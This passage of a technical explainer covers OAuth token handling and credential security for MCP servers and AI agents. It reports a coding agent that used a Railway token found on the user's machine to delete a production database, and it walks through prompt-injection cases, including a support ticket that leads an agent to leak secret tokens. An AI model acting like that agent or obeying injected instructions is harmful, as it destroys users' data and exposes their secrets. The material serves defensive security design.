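The Model Context Protocol requires refresh token rotation only for public clients, such as desktop editors. A client that runs on a company's own server can have a secret, which it must send with its refresh token. A thief who has copied only the refresh token can't use it, but one who has broken into the server may find the secret too.

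### Revocation

Revoking a grant stops the client from getting new access tokens, but those it already has may keep working. If they are JWTs, the MCP server can verify them without contacting the authorization server, so it isn't notified of the revocation. If an administrator revokes the grant at 10:05, a token that expires at 11:00 will still work for another 55 minutes.

To avoid this, the MCP server can check with the authorization server that each token it receives is still active. RFC 7662 defines this request, called introspection. The extra request slows every call, and the MCP server stops working if the authorization server is down. As a compromise, the MCP server can cache each reply for a minute, which lets a revoked token work for at most a minute longer. MCP requires servers to validate tokens but does not require introspection.

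A very broad token is also harder to revoke because, as the Model Context Protocol's security guidance points out, revoking it disrupts every workflow that uses it. If 20 agents share a token, an administrator who only suspects a theft may hesitate to stop them all, but would have less reason to if each agent had its own token.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites. Drift's customers had connected it to other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records.

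Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the attack for Google and its security firm Mandiant in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The attackers used the tokens against Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. They first counted a company's records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported them. One query requested up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the data for passwords and for access keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service.

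Salesloft said, based on Mandiant's investigation, that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud, where they took the tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attackers stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce, and no published account suggests that they misled the chat agent.

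Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. Larsen and colleagues don't give the lifetime of the access tokens. Even if each lasted only an hour, the attackers could have used the refresh tokens to get new ones throughout the period. It is unclear whether rotating the refresh tokens would have helped, since Drift was not a public client and the attackers were inside its environment.

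The companies could revoke only the tokens they knew about. Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail on 9 August, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Any Amazon keys the attackers had found in support cases would also have kept working until their owners replaced them.

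Those owners may not have known they needed to. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not tell them that tokens had been stolen. Google's warning came six days later.

The email tokens, however, worked only for the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so the attackers could not use them to read mail in a company's other accounts. Google described the number of affected accounts as very small.

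### What counts as a session

Vendors sometimes describe a token as lasting for one session, but "session" has several meanings. In MCP, the term was ambiguous even before the July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that a local server's session lasted as long as its process, while a remote server could choose whether to issue a session ID. If a server's developer had assumed that each conversation had its own session, two conversations could share data, and instructions from one could influence the other. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives as a reason for removing sessions that they had no consistent meaning across clients.

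Another reason was practical. According to Google, the session ID tied a client to the copy of the server that held its data in memory, which made it hard to spread work over many machines.

Four things remain that people might call a session:

| | Who keeps track of it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The authorization server | The user logs out or a time limit passes |
| Conversation | The host | The user closes or deletes it |
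| Task | The host, if anyone | The agent finishes the work or the user abandons it |
| Server-side state, such as a shopping basket | The MCP server | The server deletes it |

A token that lasts for one task comes closer to least privilege than one that lasts for a login or a conversation. A login may last for days and cover every program the developer uses, and a conversation may stay open for a week while the developer moves from summarising issues to publishing releases. But the authorization server can't detect when a task is over. The host would have to revoke or discard the token, and it can easily misclassify the user's next message as part of the same task or the start of another.

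The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns that an attacker may guess a state handle, the identifier a server returns for data it keeps between calls. Suppose a shopping server gives one user the handle `basket-1042`. Another user, who has a valid token of their own, guesses the handle and asks the server to change the delivery address. If the server checks only that the basket exists, it changes the address on the first user's order.

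Servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as authentication. The server returns the handle in a tool result, so the handle enters the model's context and may end up in transcripts and logs, which people don't protect as they do passwords. A handle also has no audience or scope, and the authorization server can't revoke a handle it didn't issue.

The guidance recommends using random handles that expire and storing each one with the user's identity from the verified token. If a request for `basket-1042` then comes with another user's token, the server finds nothing. But two agents working for the same user can still use each other's handles unless the server also records which client created each one.

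### Tying a token to a key

A key-bound token, unlike a bearer token, is useful only to someone who can also prove possession of a particular private key. OAuth has two standard ways to bind a token to a key.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) works at the level of individual requests. The client generates a private key and a matching public key, and proves that it has the private key when it asks for a token. The authorization server writes a hash of the public key into the token. With every later request, the client sends the token and a freshly signed proof:

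```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.example.com
Authorization: DPoP eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIs...
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOiJkcG9wK2p3dCIs...
```

The proof is a small JWT with contents like these:

```json
{
  "jti": "q7Lw2Xn9",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1791372600,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ..."
}
```

Each proof contains a unique identifier, the HTTP method, the address, the time of signing and a hash of the access token. The server verifies the signature, checks that the signing key matches the key hash in the token, and rejects a proof that is old or intended for another address. A thief who finds only the token in a log can't sign a new proof.

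DPoP gives MCP less protection than it gives an ordinary web API. An API usually has a different address for each kind of operation, so a proof for reading an order doesn't work for refunding it. An MCP client sends every tool call as a POST request to the same address, and the proof covers neither the body nor the header that names the tool. A thief who captured a token and a fresh proof could attach both to a different tool call. To prevent this, the server has to store the identifiers of recent proofs and reject repeats, and even then the thief's request might arrive before the client's.

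Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) works at the connection level. In ordinary HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves that it has the matching private key. The authorization server writes a hash of the client's certificate into the token, and the MCP server accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. This suits programs on a company's own servers. It is awkward for desktop editors, because someone has to issue and renew a certificate for each one. It is also awkward for servers behind a gateway that ends the encrypted connection, because the gateway must then reliably pass on the certificate's details.

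With either method, a thief needs the private key or a way to use it. If the client keeps the key in the same file as the token, the thief can copy both. A key inside a security chip is much harder to copy, but malicious software may still be able to get signatures from the chip while running on the developer's machine.

The core MCP specification's list of standards includes the one for bearer tokens but not those for certificate-bound tokens or DPoP, though optional extensions can add other mechanisms. A certificate-bound token uses the `Bearer` header that MCP prescribes, but DPoP needs a different one.

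Neither method stops a misled agent, because its client signs the request or uses its certificate as usual whenever the model calls a tool.

### Workload identity

A nightly agent on a company's cloud server has no user to log in and approve its access. Its operator could give it a long-lived secret, but someone would have to store and replace that secret, and it could be left in a file. With a workload identity, the agent doesn't need a long-lived secret. The cloud platform gives the running program a short-lived signed token that identifies it, and an authorization server that trusts the platform exchanges this token for an access token.

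A thief may still be able to get the short-lived credentials from the platform. Many cloud servers obtain them from a fixed internal address, `169.254.169.254`, which outsiders can't reach. The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes an attack on MCP clients that run on such a server. A malicious MCP server answers the client's first request with a 401 error that gives this internal address as the location of its metadata. The client sends a request to the address, receives the cloud credentials, and may reveal them to the attacker in a later request that includes error details.

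The guidance recommends that clients refuse to fetch metadata from private addresses, including after a redirect. Some cloud platforms also require a special header on requests for credentials, which blocks the simplest form of the attack.

A workload identity usually identifies a program, and any code that runs inside that program's environment can use it. If the nightly agent can write and run its own scripts, it can be misled into requesting the platform's credentials directly. A company that runs ten agents in one environment also gives all ten the same identity unless it separates them.

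### Where the agent's credentials are kept

A credential is most exposed in the model's context. If the developer pastes a key into the chat, the host stores it in the transcript and resends it to the model provider with each message. A stranger can then file an issue containing instructions for the model to copy the key into a tool call. URLs pose a similar risk because servers and browsers record them, so MCP forbids clients from putting access tokens in the query string.

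A configuration file keeps the key out of the conversation, but an agent with a tool for reading files may be able to open it. An environment variable can be set without a file, but a program normally passes its variables to every program it starts, so an agent that can run shell commands may be able to print them. The operating system's password store encrypts its contents and can require approval before releasing a key, but the program that receives the key can still leak it.

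A broker is a separate service that keeps the credential and adds it to requests after they leave the agent. *Least privilege for AI agents, a practical setup* (Dodds, 2026), a post on the vendor's own blog, describes a broker called Kody. The agent's code refers to a credential by name, as in `{{secret:slackBot}}`, and Kody fills in the value at the edge of the network. Each credential has a list of approved hosts that only a person can change. If a misled agent tries to send the Slack token to an attacker's server, Kody blocks the request.

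By default, Kody also inserts credentials only into request headers. Without this rule, a misled agent could write `{{secret:slackBot}}` in a Slack message, and the broker would replace the name with the real token and post it to the whole channel. Owners can also limit a credential to certain packages, so a script the agent has just written can't use it.

These restrictions protect the secret and control where requests can go, but they don't reduce what the credential permits. Dodds describes an agent that should post release notes to one Slack channel. Slack's token lets it post to any channel the bot has joined, and the broker will add the token to those requests too. A broker also holds many credentials in one place. Drift was not a broker of this kind, but it held tokens for many customers' systems, so the attackers needed to break into only one company to get them.

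### The PocketOS database deletion

In spring 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database with a credential that nobody meant it to use. The database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and was hosted by Railway. Both companies' published accounts agree that the agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume that held the database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

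PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. It found the token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, and he says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes.

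Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it had broken. A model produces such a text afterwards, in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was long-lived and had access to everything in the account, and that the API carried out the deletion immediately. He and Crane disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

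Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have protected the database. Abdelwahab describes them as limiting where a token works, not which operations it permits. Custom domains usually belong to production services. If Crane's did, even the narrowest token that could change them would have had access to the production environment, and might have been able to delete its database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for Railway's OAuth option, which the company designed for third-party apps.

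A short lifetime would probably have prevented the deletion, because a one-hour token created for earlier work on domains would have expired before the agent found it. It is less clear that key binding would have helped. The agent's request would have failed without the key, but an agent that can run commands might have used Railway's command-line program, which would have had the key.

When Crane wrote his post, he believed the most recent usable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also made the backups appear unavailable, but the company kept separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

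Railway has since changed its API so that users can undo any deletion for 48 hours, as they already could in its dashboard. It also recommends its remote MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects a client can reach. An agent can still misuse any tool in the server's fixed set, so Abdelwahab's claim that this set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The 48-hour delay is more dependable because it works regardless of which credential the agent holds, though it covers only deletions and would not stop anyone from copying the data.

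## Passing a user's authority on to another service

Many MCP servers have to call another service to do their work. Suppose the orders server from the billing example gets its orders from the company's order API at `https://orders-api.example.com`. The employee's token names the MCP server as its audience, so the server needs another way to access the API.

Developers use "passthrough" to mean carrying the employee's identity through to the API, so that the API applies the employee's own permissions. They also use it to mean forwarding the employee's token unchanged. Forwarding the token is one of several ways to carry the identity, and it is the only one MCP forbids.

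### Why MCP forbids forwarding

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol still describes token passthrough as "explicitly forbidden". *What is Token Passthrough?*, a glossary entry from the vendor PolicyLayer, explains that a server must instead act as an OAuth client itself towards the upstream service it calls and get a separate token there.

The ban on forwarding tokens largely follows from the audience rule. A token for the orders server has the wrong audience for the order API. Forwarding it to the API works only if the API ignores the audience, the orders server accepts tokens meant for the API, or both accept the same audience.

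The best reason the Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance gives against forwarding a client's token is that it lets clients bypass controls. For example, a payment tool might refuse transfers above €200 but enforce that limit only in the MCP server's code. If the server forwards the client's token to the payment API, the client must already hold a token that the API accepts. Someone who stole that token, or a misled agent that can run shell commands, could send it straight to the API and transfer €5,000.

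The guidance also warns of misleading logs. The order API would record the employee and the editor that obtained the token, although the request came from the MCP server. If a bug in the server changed 300 orders, investigators would probably start with the editor. This reason is weaker because the server could identify itself in an extra header, though the API would have to be configured to record it.

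Forwarding tokens unchecked also lets someone with a stolen token use the server as a proxy for extracting data. This is mainly a reason to check tokens, which a server could do before forwarding them. But a forwarded token would still have to work at both services, so an attacker who took over the MCP server could use it at the API.

With forwarding, the developer doesn't have to build a second login or store upstream credentials, the API applies the employee's own permissions, and an attacker who breaks into an idle server finds little to steal. In *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 rules forbade passthrough without offering a standard way to authenticate to upstream services, so even official implementations couldn't comply.

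The complaint is fair, because a developer who can't forward a user's token may instead give the server an account that can read everything. MCP's rules allow this, and it can be more dangerous than forwarding. But this is a reason to make the alternatives easier to build rather than to allow forwarding. Like forwarding, token exchange preserves the user's permissions, but it doesn't give the client a token for the API.

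### A separate grant from the user

If the upstream service belongs to another company, the MCP server can ask the user for access to it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes this for a server that also issues its own tokens, like the calendar server under the March 2025 rules. The server sends the employee to the calendar service to log in and approve the request, keeps the calendar token, and gives the client a different token that works only at the MCP server.

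The guidance requires the server to first show a page that names the client and the calendar permissions involved. Without this page, a malicious client could exploit the employee's earlier consent at the calendar service.

The client never receives the calendar token, so it can't bypass the MCP server's limits. The main drawback is that the server accumulates tokens for everyone who has connected, much as Drift did.

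### Token exchange

If the orders server and the order API trust the same authorization server, the employee doesn't need to log in again. The orders server can exchange the token it received for one that works at the API. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines the request for this exchange.

Suppose the employee's token permits `orders:read` and `orders:write`, and the agent calls a tool that only looks up an order. The orders server sends this request, with line breaks added for reading:

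```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic <the orders server's own credentials>

grant_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Agrant-type%3Atoken-exchange
&subject_token=<the employee's token>
&subject_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Forders-api.example.com
&scope=orders%3Aread
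```

The authorization server validates the employee's token, decides whether the orders server may act for this employee at the API, and issues a new token with these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "https://mcp.example.com/orders" },
  "aud": "https://orders-api.example.com",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1791372660
}
```

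The subject, `sub`, is still the employee, so the API can apply the employee's permissions. The actor claim, `act`, shows that the orders server is making the request. The audience is now the API, and the new token no longer includes write permission. If the authorization server issued the new token at 11:30, that token expires at 11:31, whereas the employee's original token lasts until noon.

Otsuka and colleagues call this an on-behalf-of token because it separately identifies the user and the agent or server acting for the user. The authorization server may also leave out `act`, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation because the API then can't distinguish the orders server from the employee.

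The orders server has to authenticate to the authorization server with its own credentials. Otherwise, anyone who stole the employee's token could exchange it for tokens that work elsewhere. The employee's token can also include a `may_act` claim naming who may act for the employee.

The server's code chooses the scope for each tool, so text in the model's input can't change that scope. But a misled agent could still call a different tool that refunds orders, and the server would then request `orders:write`.

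RFC 8693 allows the new token to be narrower than the original but doesn't require it, so an authorization server with a carelessly written policy could exchange a read-only token for one that can write. *Bounded Agents* (2026) criticizes OAuth delegation in general because the token can record who acted for whom, but the standards don't require the infrastructure to reduce permissions at each step.

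### A service account

The MCP server can also log in to the API as itself, with a service account. This suits data that doesn't belong to a particular user, such as a product catalogue, and jobs that run when no user is present.

Requests to the customer orders API all come from the same caller, whichever employee made them, so the API can't apply each employee's permissions. The MCP server has to apply them instead. If its `get_order` tool looks up any order number without checking who is asking, an employee who should see only one region's orders can read them all. The server is then a confused deputy, even if no one has misled a model.

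The operator can limit the damage by giving the account only the permissions its tools need, or by using one account for reading and another for writing. But an account that serves everyone still needs access to every record that any of its users may see.

### Comparing the four designs

| Design | What a compromised MCP server can reach | Whose name appears in the upstream logs | What revocation stops |
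|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding the client's token | Every service that accepts the tokens it receives | The user and the original client, but not the MCP server | Revoking the client's grant stops access to both services once existing tokens expire |
| Separate grant | The upstream account of every user whose token it stores, within the approved scopes | The user, with the MCP server as the client | Revoking the upstream grant stops access for that user; revoking only the MCP client's grant may leave the stored upstream token working |
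| Token exchange | Whatever the authorization server will issue in exchange for the tokens it receives | The user and the MCP server, if the token has an `act` claim | Revoking the user's grant stops new exchanges if the authorization server checks for it; tokens already issued may work until they expire |
| Service account | Everything the account permits | The MCP server only | Disabling the account stops access for everyone; only the MCP server can block one user |

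Suppose 500 employees have connected to the orders server, and 40 of them use it during the hour an attacker controls it. If the server forwards tokens, the attacker gets those 40 employees' access at every service that accepts the tokens. With separate grants, the attacker gets the stored tokens of all 500, and any stolen refresh tokens may keep working after the company regains control of the server. With token exchange, the attacker can act for the 40, and the authorization server's policy can limit that access to the order API. With a service account, the attacker can read every order the account can read, including those of employees who have never used the assistant.

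Token exchange is the best choice within one company if the authorization server supports it and has a strict policy. Another company's service usually requires a separate grant, because that company's authorization server has no reason to accept the first company's tokens.

Token exchange does less well in the revocation column. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. This hardly matters if the new token expires after a minute, but it would if the token lasted eight hours.

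### The Supabase demonstration

Passing on the user's authority doesn't help if the user has far more authority than the task needs. Supabase, which hosts databases for apps, had to respond to a demonstration of this problem in 2025.

Supabase's databases support row-level security, rules that determine which rows each role can read or change. An app can use them to show customers only their own support tickets. A role called `service_role` bypasses these rules.

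*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that General Analysis devised. A developer connects the Cursor editor to a database through Supabase's MCP server, using `service_role`. An attacker files a support ticket with instructions for the agent to read a private table, `integration_tokens`, and add its contents to the ticket. When the developer asks for the latest tickets, the agent reads the instructions and copies the secrets into the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

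Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepted that such an attack was possible and that the MCP server in the scenario ran with higher privileges. It said no leak of customer data through MCP had been reported, so the attack was known only as a demonstration. Supabase also objected that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security. This is true of the protocol, but row-level security didn't help here because the agent's role was exempt from it.

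Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a blog post from a company that sells access controls for MCP servers, lists the roles involved:

| Person or program | Role | What the role permits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, here the attacker | `anon` | Creating their own tickets and messages |
| Support worker | `support` | Reading and answering tickets, but not reading sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Any query on any table |

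With its credential, the agent had much more access than either the customer who wrote the malicious instructions or the support worker whose job it was doing, but probably no more than the developer. If the server had exchanged the developer's token for one with the same permissions, the attack would still have worked.

The agent should have run under the support worker's role, where its query for `integration_tokens` would have failed. As Willison points out, a read-only connection would also have stopped the agent from writing the secrets into the ticket. But the agent could still have read them, and might have leaked them through another connected tool, such as one that sends email.

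Supabase now hosts an MCP server with an OAuth login and recommends restricting it to a single project and to a read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user that can't write. The developer sets both restrictions in the server's address, for example by adding `?read_only=true`. Without them, the server can read and write to all projects. Neither setting limits the agent to particular tables, so a read-only agent could presumably still read `integration_tokens`. Supabase also offers a separate MCP server through which an app's users can connect to the app's data. In 2025, Supabase described that approach as building on the app's existing permissions and row-level rules, which makes it a much better fit for answering support tickets.

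### Narrowing permissions along a chain of agents

An agent may also delegate part of a task to another agent, which may delegate further. Suppose an employee asks an assistant why order 5512 is late. The assistant asks a delivery agent, which asks a courier company's agent for tracking details. If each agent passes on its token unchanged, the courier's agent can do everything the assistant can.

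Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem: the last request is properly authenticated but no longer connected to what the user authorized. Ideally, permissions shrink, or at least never grow, at each step. If A₀ is the assistant's set of permissions and A₁ and A₂ are those of the next two agents, then

`A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂`

With token exchange, each agent must ask the authorization server for a narrower token for the next agent. A middle agent can't widen its permissions if the server refuses any scope that the incoming token lacks. South considers token exchange suitable for centrally managed systems and, for more decentralized networks, recommends token formats that let holders narrow their own tokens.

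The authorization server can record the chain by nesting one `act` claim inside another, but RFC 8693 allows services to consider only the current actor in the chain when deciding access. Earlier actors are informational. If the company stops trusting the delivery agent, a service further along can see that agent's name in the token but can't refuse the request for that reason.

Macaroons are tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer, by adding restrictions called caveats. They use HMAC, a function that computes a signature from a key and some text. The issuer signs the token's identifier with a secret key K, and each new caveat uses the previous signature as its key:

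```text
s₀ = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "scope = orders:read")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order = 5512")
```

The assistant has a macaroon with the first caveat and the signature s₁. It adds a second caveat, computes s₂, and gives the delivery agent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₁. The delivery agent can add a third caveat in the same way. To remove the caveat that limits the token to order 5512, it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The order API has K, so it can recompute the sequence of signatures and reject a token whose caveats don't match its signature.

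This prevents the delivery agent from getting more access than the assistant gave it, but the assistant doesn't have to add a caveat. A careless or misled assistant could hand over its own token unchanged. Surapani and colleagues add that the service checking the token has to be able to interpret the caveats. An API that ignored `order = 5512` would let the delivery agent read every order.

*AgentCap* (2026) proposes stricter checks. Each agent signs the narrower token it passes on. A token that widens its parent's permissions is invalid, and separate rules set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking each one's signature, restrictions and revocation status. Revoking the delivery agent's token would therefore also disable the courier agent's, which token exchange doesn't guarantee. But verifiers need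 up-to-date revocation information, so they lose some of the independence that makes macaroons attractive.

These checks can add little delay. *AIP* (2026) describes token chains for MCP and A2A based on Biscuits, a newer token format that also lets holders narrow a token's permissions themselves. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a multi-agent test using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system accounted for 0.086% of the total response time. It also rejected all 600 attacks in the paper's own tests, though a misled agent that stays within its token's limits would still pass these checks.

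Ibrahim and Li propose keeping delegations in a central graph instead of in tokens. An agent's access to a folder could then extend to the files inside it, and an administrator could change that access while the agent was running. Their system supports full, limited and conditional delegation, and can optionally limit the length of a delegation chain. However, every access decision depends on the central system.

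Narrowing a token doesn't prevent dangerous combinations of permitted actions either. As *Bounded Agents* notes, a token that allows both reading documents and sending email can't forbid emailing confidential documents to outsiders.

### Transaction tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token for requests that pass through several services inside one organization. A gateway exchanges the user's access token for a signed token that describes a single transaction and lasts minutes or less. The paper's example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. A compromised service that handles the request can't change 100 to 10,000, because the signature would no longer match.

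Each service must forward the transaction token unchanged. This differs from the forwarding that MCP forbids because the token's audience is the whole trust domain, a group of systems under the same security controls. Services also send the token in its own header and must not use it as an access token.

The permissions therefore normally stay the same along the chain. They should be narrow from the start, and they must not exceed those of the access token that the gateway exchanged. If the token service can't determine that token's scope, it must refuse the request. It may later replace a transaction token with a narrower one, but never with a broader one. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that a thief can replay a transaction token, so a compromised service might use it elsewhere in the trust domain until the token expires.

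This design suits a share purchase better than it suits many agent tasks. When an employee asks an assistant to sort out a late order, nobody knows at the start whether the solution will be a phone call, a replacement or a refund. A draft IETF extension would have the token service replace the token whenever one agent hands over to another, while keeping the original user and actor fixed.

### The state of the IETF drafts

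The IETF has published token exchange as a standard, but the documents that would adapt it to chains of agents are still drafts.

*Transaction Tokens* has progressed furthest. The IETF's OAuth working group held a last call for objections that ended on 10 April 2026. The version of 30 July has the group's consensus and is waiting for a write-up. The group plans to submit it for final review in December. *Transaction Tokens* covers only one trust domain and refers to a separate draft for requests that cross into another. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) proposes a way to carry a transaction's authority to a partner company without revealing internal credentials.

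Other proposals address how tokens identify the agents involved. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards have the `act` claim but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token, or to state what type of actor it names. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve a chain of actors across several exchanges, including some that disclose only part of the chain. Both are individual proposals that expire in 2026 unless renewed, the first on 1 November and the second on 17 December.

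In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that services could verify cryptographically. They reported that a project at NIST, the US standards agency, had identified the lack of a standard format as an obstacle to adoption by large companies. The assistant's employer and the courier company would therefore have to agree on a format themselves. Otherwise, they would have to start a new grant at the boundary between them and lose the verifiable link to the employee's original request.

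## Client identity and consent: who receives the token

A token that works at only one server, can only read issues and expires in ten minutes can still do harm if the authorization server issues it to an impostor. The impostor doesn't need to steal the token, and binding it to a key doesn't help because the impostor holds the key.

The authorization server relies on the client's name, which it shows on the consent page, and the client's redirect address, which determines where the browser takes the authorization code. Model Context Protocol describes a malicious client that gives its name as Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. A user who recognises the name may approve the request and give the attacker access to the account.

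With most OAuth software, the client's developer chooses which services to support and registers the client with each one. In MCP, the user often makes that choice by pasting a server's address into the client. As a result, the client's developer and the server's operator have usually never heard of each other's software, as *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) describes.

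### Three ways to get a client ID

A client needs a client ID before it can send a user to an authorization server. The oldest way to get one is for the client's developer, or the user, to register the client in advance with the server, which issues the ID and sometimes a secret. The server's operator can check who is applying, but connecting ten editors to 1,000 authorization servers would take 10,000 registrations, and some of the servers won't exist yet when an editor ships.

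With dynamic registration, the client sends its name and redirect address to the authorization server and receives an ID. Nobody checks the details, so an impostor can register as Claude Desktop with its own redirect address.

Dynamic registration also causes administrative trouble. Each installed copy of an application usually registers separately, and Model Context Protocol notes that an administrator may therefore see thousands of records for one application. Anyone can add records to the database without logging in, and the authorization server has no safe way to tell a client that its ID is no longer valid.

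With a client ID metadata document, a client does not have to register separately with each authorization server. The server fetches the document from the address that serves as the client's ID, so each client needs only one document, however many servers it connects to.

| Method | Who vouches for the client's details | What someone has to set up | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration in advance | The authorization server's operator, if it checks them | One registration per client at each authorization server | First, if the client already has an ID there |
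| Client ID metadata document | Whoever controls the client's domain | One document per client | Second, if the authorization server supports it |
| Dynamic registration | Nobody | Usually one registration per installed copy at each authorization server | Third; deprecated since July 2026 |

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives the order of preference for the three methods. If none is available, the client asks the user to enter an ID by hand.

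The July 2026 rules also require a client that registers dynamically to state whether it is a web or native application, such as a desktop program. Duende Software (2026), which sells identity software, shows how an authorization server can then reject a web client without an HTTPS redirect address, or a native client that uses plain HTTP for anything but localhost. These checks catch unsafe addresses, but an impostor with a valid HTTPS address still passes.

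Under another July 2026 rule, clients must store registered credentials under the address of the issuer that provided them and must not use them with any other issuer. Otherwise, an editor that received a secret from `auth.example.com` could send it to an attacker if the MCP server's metadata later listed the attacker's authorization server. A client ID metadata document contains no secret, so the client can use the same ID with any authorization server.

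### What a metadata document proves

The editor in the earlier flow used the client ID `https://editor.example/client.json`. The document at that address might look like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://editor.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Editor",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:8976/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code"],
  "response_types": ["code"],
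  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The last line means that the editor has no secret or key to authenticate with. The authorization server checks that `client_id` exactly matches the address it fetched and that the redirect address in the request is on the list. If an attacker uses the editor's client ID but asks for the code to be sent to `https://attacker.example/callback`, the server rejects the request.

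The document therefore proves that whoever controls `editor.example` chose this name and these redirect addresses, but the name can still be misleading. An attacker can buy `editor-login.example` and publish a document there that also uses the name "Example Editor". Carleton and Parecki recommend displaying the client's hostname prominently, which helps users who know the right one.

An authorization server can also decide which domains it trusts. A public weather service might accept any client with a valid document, while a company might accept only the two editors it has approved. With dynamic registration, the company could not reliably recognise those editors. But trusting domains makes them valuable to attackers, since an attacker who takes over `editor.example` can change the redirect addresses for every user of the editor.

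The document is also no help in identifying a program on the user's own computer. Any local program can listen on a localhost port. Carleton and Parecki describe how a malicious one could impersonate the editor:

1. It starts an authorization request with the editor's real client ID.
2. It listens on the port that the editor normally uses.
3. The user approves the request, and the browser delivers the code to the malicious program.

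The authorization server fetches the genuine document, and the user sees the genuine name. PKCE doesn't stop the attack because the malicious program started the flow and has the verifier. The Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to display the hostname of the redirect address, but this is `localhost` for both a genuine desktop editor and a malicious program impersonating it. It also recommends an extra warning for clients that use only localhost addresses. Genuine desktop editors would trigger it too, so users may learn to ignore it.

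This attack requires the user to run a malicious program, which is harder to arrange than a click on a link. Such a program might also be able to read the editor's stored tokens directly, but impersonating the editor lets it request permissions the editor never had.

A better option for web-based clients is to keep a private key on their own servers and publish the matching public key through the metadata document. For desktop programs, a Model Context Protocol proposal by Carleton and Parecki would have the publisher's server sign a short-lived statement after the user logs in there. The program then shows this statement to the authorization server. Carleton and Parecki concede that an attacker could still relay requests to the publisher's signing service. A stronger check would have the operating system confirm that the program is genuine, but they left that out of their proposal.

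Metadata documents create a new risk for authorization servers, which must fetch an address chosen by an unknown client. An attacker could give the address of an internal administration page. The proposal (Parecki and Smith, 2026) advises servers to validate the address, fetch the document only after the user has logged in, and limit the size of the response. It is still an Internet-Draft, so these details may change.

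### The consent-cookie attack

An attacker can sometimes get a token without the user seeing a consent page. This can happen when an MCP server acts as a proxy between MCP clients and another company's service, as the calendar server in the March 2025 example does.

Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work:

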